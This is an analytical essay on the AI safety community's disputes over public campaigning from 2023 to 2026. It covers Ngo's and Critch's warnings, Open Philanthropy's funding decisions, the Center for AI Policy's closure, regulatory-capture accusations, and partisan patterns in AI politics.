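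Kulveit preferred to say that people could lose control of their future, and avoided warnings like "your kids will die". He liked a colleague's comparison of people to a herd of cows whose fate depends on the farmer. In his experience the approach worked. Technical journalists had become reasonably well informed, and many of the people he spoke to admitted in private that they were worried too. But he had turned down most interview requests, so he was usually talking to journalists he had chosen. He also had no evidence of how the same audience would have responded to a more alarming message.

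Many people shared his belief that alarm is hard to direct. A commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, another Mowshowitz essay, agreed that mass movements are hard to aim at exactly the right policy, but warned that a movement to shut AI down might arrive even if the safety community didn't want one. Without experts to guide it, that movement might be "a much stupider worse version of itself". On this view, staying out would not give the community more control over public fear.

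Both sides could cite events after 2023. Safety groups condemned an attack aimed at an AI company's chief executive, while other opponents of AI celebrated it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested after the attack that the community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. This concern is close to Kulveit's, but the article recommends more organising.

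### Ngo's two futures for the community

Richard Ngo thought the pause debate was partly about what kind of community AI safety would become. On the EA Forum in September 2023, he described two possible futures and said he had deliberately exaggerated both.

In the first scenario, safety researchers know more about the most advanced models than anyone else. Their field feels like early hacker culture, when enthusiasts explored computers for the pleasure of understanding them. The best young machine-learning researchers join because it has the most interesting conversations about the models. They build demonstrations at hackathons, learn the main ideas about alignment along the way, and do better research because they use the models constantly. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent people are ready to work for the new institutions.

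In the second scenario, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of those who know most about AI. Members overstate the dangers of existing models to win support, and they treat despair as a sign that someone takes the problem seriously. Safety advocates block useful alignment research, just as some environmentalists block nuclear power. They might object to interpretability because it could also help people build more powerful AI. The resulting laws are full of loopholes because advocates have cared more about making a statement than about the details.

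Ngo based two details in the second future on real cases. Someone in an AI safety space had told a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, that the friend was "worse than Hitler". Ngo also knew of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt the money would add to the problem. He did not say how common either experience was.

Ngo added a note disclosing his job at OpenAI within an hour of another forum user's request. That user had once worked at Google and recalled becoming much fonder of advertising while there, then more cynical about it after leaving. Ngo's employer would clearly gain if the community treated AI developers as colleagues. But he thought campaigning for strong regulation could be valuable, and he too wanted AI development to slow down. He asked pause campaigners to look for approaches that would keep his first future possible.

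Many readers disagreed. One called the choice false because members of the safety community could agree with activists when they were right and disagree when they were wrong. Another showed how easily the good and bad futures could be reversed. In that reader's version, friendly technical researchers might make steady but overly slow progress on interpretability while drawing more talent into building dangerous systems. A movement like environmentalism, meanwhile, might form broad coalitions, win national laws and direct hundreds of billions of dollars to solutions, as climate campaigners had done for clean energy.

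Ngo accepted that he had chosen his details to make a point. But he thought money would speed up alignment research much less than it had sped up clean energy, because progress in alignment is harder to measure, lack of funding holds it back less often, and the systems researchers study keep changing. He therefore did not want to trade a culture of clear thinking for political success. His argument depends heavily on this difference between alignment and clean energy, because a less pleasant community might be worth accepting if more money and stricter laws could provide enough time or enough good research.

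Another reader suspected that Ngo simply preferred the future in which his job was fun. Ngo replied that people do better research when they enjoy it. A former organiser of Fridays for Future, the school climate strikes, disputed Ngo's picture of environmentalism. The organiser wrote that climate activists and scientists had supported each other and that the strikers had always told people to listen to the science, but admitted that the activists' opposition to nuclear power had been a mistake.

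People also argued about whether to use and pay for ChatGPT. A reader who was not an AI researcher saw nothing unreasonable in refusing to fund OpenAI, which had done so much to start the AI race. Ngo replied that AI would soon improve productivity so much that safety people who avoided it would be like hackers who refused to use computers. The reader agreed that researchers should use the latest models, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about whether everyone else should.

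Ngo's most useful evidence was a forum exchange in which someone dismissed research on the internal workings of models. The critic saw no good reason to think the research would help with long-term safety and feared that AI companies would use it to make their products look safe. Ngo asked those who disagreed with him whether they expected this attitude to spread as the community took up activism, or thought it would be good if it did. One reader answered that people should oppose the research if the criticism was true and support it if it was false. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer Ngo's question about whether activists could tell if the criticism was true.

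### Critch's plea for less vilification

Some of the hostility that Ngo described was already visible in March. In the comments on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged effective altruists to set aside their close ties to the industry and treat companies that did not take the danger seriously as "the real X risks". Another commenter agreed and recommended thinking of these companies as something like ExxonMobil.

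In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked on existential risk for about twelve years, objected that people were attacking OpenAI too much, which he thought probably made disaster more likely. He had himself signed the pause letter early, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, or below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI.

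Critch argued that OpenAI attracted the most criticism because it was the most open. It had released products that anyone could try, published its plans and told Congress about the risks, so critics had plenty to quote. Companies that saw how the public treated OpenAI would say less, and the world would know less about the danger. He thought the company had done more good than harm, mainly by giving the public something concrete to discuss.

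He was much harsher about Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and wanted the American government to ban it from training large models because of its "reckless deployment" of AI. Readers found the contrast odd. One pointed out that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen to work with it, which was predictable.

Another reader argued that Critch's view of OpenAI depended on what drives progress in AI. If progress depends on the falling price of computing, OpenAI's early releases gave the world useful notice and barely brought the danger closer. If it depends on new ideas, the releases took away time that alignment researchers needed. The reader thought new ideas mattered more and guessed that OpenAI had brought a system like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years. A different reader thought Google had been only about six months behind, in which case OpenAI's haste did little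 harm.

Neither estimate settles whether attacks on OpenAI were wise. A company that has done harm can still become more secretive if people punish it for being candid. Critics could partly avoid this by attacking specific decisions, such as the partnership with Microsoft, while crediting the company for speaking about the risks.

Critch also saw LeCun as an example of the harm hostility could do. He had once found LeCun's opinions on AI thoughtful, including the argument that good laws would matter for safety. Between about 2015 and 2020, he wrote, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, whose public arguments then became much worse. Critch partly blamed the advocates and regretted not speaking up. He worried that similar treatment would make it harder to talk honestly with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

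He quoted none of the rude remarks, and LeCun may have hardened his views for other reasons. The rudeness also happened before the community turned to public campaigning, so campaigning did not cause this quarrel with a leading AI researcher, though it could bring many more people into similar ones.

Critch thought May 2023 was a poor time for protests because companies were just starting to acknowledge the danger in public. But he did not want to discourage anyone from protesting, since he considered peaceful protest essential to democracy. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, he wanted the community to take unfairness, bias and unemployment seriously, and to stop using dismissive labels such as "near-termist" for people who worked on them. He argued that a society that was falling apart could not cooperate against larger dangers.

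### What they expected to happen

These four authors gave warnings rather than formal forecasts, and only Ó hÉigeartaigh named a year. But later events could still support or contradict each warning.

| Author | What he expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | If no catastrophe is close by about 2028, the warnings of 2023 will look foolish and leaders will be harder to persuade | Leaders and the public worry as much as in 2023, or more, without a catastrophe |
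| Kulveit | As alarm spreads, advocates reward high estimates of doom, overlook progress on alignment and draw more people into the race | Well-known advocates lower their estimates after good results and keep their followers, and few new AI companies cite the danger as a reason to exist |
| Ngo | As activism grows, more advocates oppose useful safety research and skilled AI researchers stay away | Activist groups grow while AI researchers keep joining safety work, and activists support research such as interpretability |
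| Critch | If people single out OpenAI for attack, it and other companies will say less about the dangers of AI | Companies under heavy criticism keep speaking and publishing as openly as before |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction applies only if dangerous AI takes longer than the public expected. If it arrives before 2028, the warnings of 2023 will not have been premature. Critch's prediction is the hardest to check, because a company may say less about danger mainly out of worry about lawsuits or competitors rather than criticism from the safety community.

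## What funders would and would not pay for

Objections to campaigning mattered most when funders shared them, because a funder could decide whether a campaign group survived. In December 2023 a critic complained that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, did not seem to support the best-known campaigners and had not explained why. Trevor Levin, who worked there, replied at length but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

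### Levin's view of the campaigners

Levin wrote that Open Philanthropy was keen to fund advocacy but had needed time to hire people who understood it. So far it had paid for work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes scientific and industrial progress, and by the economist Sam Hammond. Levin said both had a strong record of explaining policy to policymakers. He did not yet know in detail how either project was going.

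He liked more groups than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund, partly because some suited other donors better. In Europe he admired the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a policy group that worked with officials in Brussels. The institute's controversial steps, such as the pause letter, got people talking about AI, and he thought this had made The Future Society's conversations with policymakers more productive. Elmore had made much the same argument about outsiders helping insiders.

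He thought the Center for AI Policy was doing good work and learning quickly, though it had a short record. He was less happy with Control AI's campaign against responsible scaling policies. He agreed that the policies were insufficient, but Control AI had called them counterproductive, and he feared this would discourage companies from adopting any.

Levin was undecided about Elmore and PauseAI. He liked a protest at which activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper on releasing AI models openly, and he thought making more people aware of the danger was very valuable. But he worried that the activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. He thought the demand for a pause seemed popular with the public and might start a useful discussion of narrower rules, but that it might also put off the experts whom policymakers trust.

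Levin cared more about whether people were good at advocacy than about which kind they chose. He wanted people with long experience in Congress to meet staffers, good writers to start blogs, and successful animal campaigners to try their methods on AI. He shared the old worry that a clumsy campaigner could make things harder for everyone else. He was also "very, very nervous" about campaigners winning in the short term with bad arguments, and noted that members of Congress had already questioned the rigour of AI safety research.

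Levin described a shortage of staff, a high standard for applicants and doubts about particular messages, none of which amounted to a refusal on principle. He conceded that Open Philanthropy had published less of its thinking than was ideal, but said an increasingly adversarial climate limited how open it could be without harming the groups it supported. Publishing less may have protected those groups, but campaigners could not tell which of Levin's reasons applied to them.

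### Muehlhauser's explanation a year later

In late 2024, Muehlhauser gave a fuller account of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking. He wrote that most guesses he had heard about why it declined particular projects were wrong. Often the staff thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another funder was a better fit. His team itself spent almost no time advocating specific policies. Most of its AI money went to training people and producing basic knowledge, because the staff were unsure which risks were worst and what would reduce them.

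Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. This limit was awkward because Republicans were about to take control of Congress and the presidency. Muehlhauser said he regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that the main constraint was a lack of good projects. A critic doubted this and pointed out that those donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, which would discourage anyone thinking of starting a conservative group.

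In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk from AI. He thought people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he wrote that public argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and companies' scaling policies, to dozens of people who had worked for years behind the scenes.

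These views are in some tension. If political will is what the field lacks most, funders have a strong reason to pay people to build it. Muehlhauser would presumably answer that funding would build little political will until the public can see the danger for itself. The Center for AI Policy made the opposite judgment about timing.

### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of the original team left soon after the first professional hires that winter. Thomas Larsen, its first head, left in the spring of 2024. According to his successor, Jason Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that the center could succeed before superintelligence arrived. Green-Lowe was a lawyer who had joined to write the center's model bill. The center did not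 reach its full size of ten people until January 2025.

In a May 2025 appeal to readers, Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional staff in just under two years, or about 18 a month. Akash Wasil had held 25 to 35 a month on his own in the spring of 2023, but those were introductions, while the center tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Green-Lowe wanted these staff to know and trust his team before a crisis made Congress want to act. He thought the safety community had wasted such a moment in the spring of 2023, when legislators were alarmed but nobody had a bill or a lobbying network ready.

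Meetings are easy to count but say little about influence. Green-Lowe offered some better evidence:

- Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power. None of those bills passed.
- Three offices quoted the center's support in press releases about their bills.
- The center was the only group listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.
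- Fourteen university teams came to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

After the center closed, a former staff member was franker about its results, writing that "we don't really know" what difference it made. The center had mostly been preparing for a future opportunity, so a funder could not easily test whether it was succeeding.

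Money was easy to raise in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but only about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. In 2025 the center's income fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of May.

Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Scott Alexander. He said none of them had shared a specific criticism of the center's work. Some had found more promising projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that the center was not a good use of money. He did not say which funder gave which reason.

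Despite its appeal, the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept enough money to review important federal bills in private and support a network of volunteers. It said that to start again it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all.

### Three researchers for every advocate

After the appeal, Green-Lowe wrote a series of posts arguing that the whole field spent its money badly. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

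He counted them from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He put people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" in the first group and people who worked in government relations or communications in the second. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, who mainly forecast AI progress. He also left out his own ten colleagues because he expected them to lose their jobs.

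He kept the list of names private because many of the organisations disliked attention, but offered to show it to people he trusted. Other readers could not check how he had classified anyone. The ratio stays near 3 under some obvious changes. Counting all ten of his colleagues as advocates lowers it to about 3.1. He also allowed for researchers doing some advocacy themselves. If each spent a tenth of their time on it and was half as effective as a professional, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates, for a ratio of about 2.8.

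Green-Lowe thought the AI governance field was wrong to put research ahead of advocacy. He argued that a building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two friends building a house should both pick up hammers. He saw the field's central job as persuading governments to change companies' incentives, and thought researchers helped only if someone turned their ideas into a bill and someone else took it to Congress. He would have put most people into advocacy and perhaps 10% to 20% into drafting laws and similar practical support.

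He also estimated how little time a congressional staffer has for any one idea. Suppose the staffer works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each area contains 20 topics, and each topic has 25 competing proposals:

3,000 ÷ (6 × 20 × 25) = 1 hour per proposal per year

Allowing for interruptions, he thought the real figure was 20 or 30 minutes. No staffer would spend that time on a long academic paper. His own meetings suggested that staffers lacked much simpler information. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were very surprised when he told them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

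### What the ratio leaves open

A headcount cannot show whether the next person hired would be more useful as a researcher or an advocate. The builders in Green-Lowe's example already know what kind of house they want, but in 2023 even the policies Muehlhauser favoured were not ready to use. Green-Lowe replied that this was no longer an excuse by 2025, and he listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, and that nobody had drafted in detail. But his list is at least as good a reason to hire more people to draft laws as it is to hire more lobbyists.

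Research and advocacy are also less distinct than they appear from the ratio. Levin thought some of the most useful advocacy "looks a lot like research", because someone has to explain an idea clearly before officials can judge it. Green-Lowe's center had two lobbyists on a staff of ten, and he said they could not do their jobs without policy experts, organisers and a communications director.

Funders also had reason to be more careful with advocacy than with research, because a failed campaign can leave behind a bad law or turn one party against the cause, while a failed research project usually wastes only money. The former staff member accepted that this justified a higher standard for advocacy groups, but thought funders had set it too high. Some funders also feared that one group's meeting with a staffer would use up time that a better group needed. The former staff member doubted this,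 noting that Congressman Foster had gone to other AI safety events after visiting the center's exhibits.

The strongest reply to Green-Lowe concerned his organisation. One commenter on the appeal warned that when every major funder has declined a well-known group, outsiders should suspect that the funders know something they don't. Funders hear private complaints but have little reason to publish them. The commenter said outsiders could not see, for example, whether the organisation had offended people or was getting in other groups' way, and pointed out that other advocacy groups were not so desperate for money.

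Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted such criticism if anyone had given it to him. One major donor had at least described its method of asking how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should have favoured the center, since its bill was less likely to pass than other groups' bills but would do far more good. But a donor using the same method could reasonably conclude that the bill had no realistic chance of passing.

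The former staff member came to take these doubts more seriously. People familiar with the funders said the center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders had also disagreed about strategy, which contributed to two founders leaving early. Nobody the former staff member spoke to thought the center had done more harm than good.

The timing fits a loss of confidence in the center better than a general refusal to pay for lobbying. Donors had supported the center in 2024, and some kept funding other lobbying groups after it closed. Levin had praised it in 2023, so its openness about extinction had probably not ruled it out with everyone at Open Philanthropy. But some funders had told Green-Lowe that they had lost faith in politics, so a better-run center might also have struggled.

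Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds. Using public biographies, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political experts at the five main AI safety funders, almost the same ratio as in the field. He concluded that researchers preferred to fund people like themselves. He sent the funders a draft, and several sent factual corrections, but none gave an explanation that satisfied him. The similar ratios do not show which caused the other, since a field made up mostly of researchers will also draw most of its grantmakers from them. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting the center.

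Some readers suspected a financial motive, because several funders had money in AI companies or close ties to people who did. Jaan Tallinn fits this theory poorly, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still funded groups that wanted to slow AI down, including the Center for AI Policy. The former staff member thought it more likely that some funders sincerely trusted the companies and saw less need to lobby against them.

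### Who paid for campaigning instead

American tax law made lobbying groups harder to fund. Many are 501(c)(4) organisations, which can lobby for particular laws much more freely than ordinary charities but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Many foundations and charitable accounts cannot give to them at all. The former staff member reviewed the grants that AI safety funders had published by 2025 and found little support for groups of this kind:

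| Funder | Published support for 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several grants, including to the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode |
| Future of Life Institute | Ran a lobbying arm of its own and had recently funded Encode |
| Founders Pledge | None, because it excluded such groups |
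| Long-Term Future Fund | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | None listed, but it did not publish most of its grants |

Founders Pledge came closest to refusing on principle, though its rule concerned an organisation's legal form, not its message. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn supports, also funded PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute could afford to campaign because Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it a very large donation.

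The former staff member guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety spending went to direct lobbying, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year. But the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%, and total spending anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. If $20 million is about right, the Center for AI Policy's minimum budget would have been 8% of all direct lobbying spending, enough for its closure to matter to the wider lobbying effort.

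Small donors could fill only part of the gap. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal gave $10,000. Manifund, a site that passes donations to projects, had declined to fund the center itself but offered to pass on other people's donations. Its staff were willing to send at least $50,000 this way, but were unsure whether they could handle the full $400,000 the center had asked for, because charities can give only limited sums to lobbying groups. Another reader would give only if enough other people did, since a donation would achieve little if the center closed anyway.

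Other writers tried to direct small donors towards advocacy. *Where I am donating in 2024* argued for funding people to campaign for a pause instead of funding more research. *Stop donating to AI safety research* later argued that individuals should support lobbying groups because large funders could not easily do so. A commenter objected that many advocacy groups, including PauseAI US, are ordinary charities. If a foundation declines to fund one of these, tax law is probably not the reason. In the discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, another reader said it was hard to tell which groups were effective or most needed money. Small donors faced the same difficulty as Open Philanthropy, but with less time and less access to private information.

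### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, continued to favour experienced policy specialists. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, invited projects in AI policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. Typical grants were between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. The Center for AI Policy's minimum budget would have fallen within that range.

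Coefficient Giving had also made large policy grants in 2025. Readers correcting a writer's figures in one forum discussion pointed to grants to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Global Shield, which campaigns for governments to prepare for catastrophes. The writer replied that these groups all appeared to be ordinary charities. Whether Coefficient Giving funded much advocacy therefore depended partly on whether the term covered any effort to persuade officials or only lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby more freely.

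In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, as its first managing director of public policy, in charge of its work on American AI policy and its own relations with government. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning that it had changed policies that would otherwise have stayed the same. The appointment partly met Green-Lowe's demand for political experience among grantmakers. Watney was also a leader of one of the two advocacy projects that Levin had named in 2023, which suggests that the funder still preferred much the same kind of advocate.

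A lack of staff is a plausible reason for some refusals. Open Philanthropy had warned in an earlier call for AI governance projects that it might stop taking applications if it had too few people to assess them. But a staff shortage would explain delays and missed opportunities better than it would explain a consistent preference for think tanks over protest groups.

Donors did pay for some political campaigns. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the successful campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws had relied on philanthropy. By 2026 money was also reaching election campaigns through groups that did not name their donors. Transformer criticised one such group, Public First Action, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Published grants therefore give an increasingly incomplete picture of who pays for AI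 safety campaigning.

The donors who disagreed about campaigning may still depend on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both Tallinn and Moskovitz held much of their wealth in AI. If he is right, a collapse in the value of AI companies would cut the budgets of both campaigners and quiet researchers. A commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would also be worth less if AI stalled.

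## Did campaigning bring partisan conflict and accusations of capture?

Two of the critics' warnings from 2023 were specific enough to check three years later. They predicted that opponents would accuse campaigners of regulatory capture, and that public pressure would turn AI safety into one party's cause. Accusations of capture came within months, but most targeted AI companies and advisers who worked out of public view, rather than protesters. Parts of AI policy became partisan, but voters in both parties stayed about equally worried, and the parties in Congress divided most over data centres.

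### Who drew the accusations of capture

The most detailed accusation concerned people who had avoided publicity. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

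Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that few companies could meet the terms of a licence, so licensing would entrench the leading ones. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those: it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on those rich companies and so help smaller ones. Both could be right, because a licence required only for the largest models would spare a start-up while it builds small ones but hinder it when it tries to catch up. Anthropic was not obviously seeking this advantage, since its co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that licensing "looks like picking winners".

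Much of the anger was about concealment. That April, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, had emailed a licensing proposal to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND said he asked for this because the proposal was not yet final. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where Horizon's fellows came from. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

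Lazzaro (2023) repeated the story in Fortune four days later and called the influence covert. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic described the money behind AI fellows as "overwhelmingly lopsided". These articles were about quiet work inside government, which the objectors to campaigning preferred. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, told legislators openly that it feared extinction and wanted AI licensing, so reporters had no hidden aim to uncover. As a defender of quiet work could reply, probably nobody would have investigated the fellows if AI had not become a public subject. But ChatGPT had already made it one, and in May Sam Altman himself had asked the Senate for licensing.

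At the end of October, two well-known machine-learning researchers made accusations of capture against people who warned publicly about AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI lab Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models. Yann LeCun, writing to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. This comes closest to what the critics of campaigning had predicted, because Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter, but LeCun accused the companies of seeking capture and the campaigners only of helping them. LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away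 its models and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so.

In December, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose who received its planned grants for outside research on AI safety. They also doubted the quality of the field's research, which they thought relied too much on citing itself. They objected more to favouritism and weak science than to capture, and the public had hardly heard of the grants.

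David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known later accusation. In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws. He was attacking both the company's public warnings and its lobbying. Dario Amodei answered that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year. That is a good answer about start-ups, but the law would still apply to a rival that had just grown past the limit.

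*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a political group that campaigned for AI safety rules. This made accusations of capture easier to make, because anyone who suspected a leading AI company of paying for the regulation of its own industry could now point to a public donation.

### Voters stayed close together

In the spring of 2023, Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for a pause. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew found a larger gap on regulation, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump's presidency is enough to explain a gap in that direction, without any effect from AI campaigning.

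By 2026 AI was generally unpopular. A Council on Foreign Relations article reported that 46% of voters felt negatively about it and 26% positively, and that calls for regulation came from both left and right.

Votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, showed the same agreement. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions. Such votes tend to happen where opposition is already strong, so they are a poor guide to the whole country, but a partisan issue would have divided voters in these places too.

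People's reasons had little to do with extinction. Voters complained about electricity bills and water, and some told the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan that data centres were "soulless" places where nobody worked. Persily thought AI executives' public warnings, including those about lost jobs, had added to the anxiety.

### Legislators divided over the president and data centres

Congress was fairly united at first. In 2023 Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed licences for advanced AI. Mitt Romney, another Republican senator, said that testimony on the dangers from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

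The first clear party split followed President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The platform attacked a policy that a Democratic president had adopted without a vote in Congress, and it did not mention a pause or the open letters.

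Scepticism also grew for reasons unrelated to party. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign against strict rules, joined by the chip-maker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had been "freaked out" by the most advanced systems in 2023, now said he would need to know what the threat was before legislating.

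Preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws, then divided Republicans. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to negotiate a shorter ban, then gave up and moved to remove it from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Senators were less united than that vote suggests, because the ban was clearly going to lose by then and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. But many Republicans had opposed the ban before the vote, including governors who wanted to keep their states' laws.

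After Congress left a similar ban out of the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue for Voters* argued that the order defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states and disrupted the usual party positions. Anton Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected the order to commit the industry's allies to one more attempt at preemption in 2026. In March the White House published a national framework that again focused on overriding state laws. Throughout, the sharpest conflict was between the president and members of both parties.

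Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has the best measure of party division among legislators. Newsweek used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

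This counts against the 2023 prediction. If campaigns about extinction had made safety a party issue, the gap should have appeared on safety, but it appeared on a subject that was hardly part of those campaigns. The scores are limited evidence because journalists assigned them and an average can hide disagreements within a party. They also describe the Congress that sat before the election, and many of its Republicans lost their seats.

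### Donors divided by company

Donors divided more sharply than voters or legislators, but not at first along party lines. In August 2025 industry investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A network called Public First then campaigned for safety rules. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The groups that Gage calls AI populists were more partisan. They wanted to make AI money a political liability and make the Democrats the party that stood up to the industry.

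| Network | Main backers | Record in the general election of November 2026, from Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races out of three; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won; of five Republicans, one won |
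| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

By Gage's count, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's groups, although one of the latter, Leading the Future, still had more than $20 million left. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and reached a total of $250 million. In close races, most of that money went to candidates who lost.

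The results provide little evidence about AI, because Democrats won by a landslide and party alone would have predicted eight of the nine Public First results in the table. The populists' record of eleven wins from eleven contests is also less impressive than it looks. Both of their groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different opponents, nine of them Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. Gage warned that the effect of the money was hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

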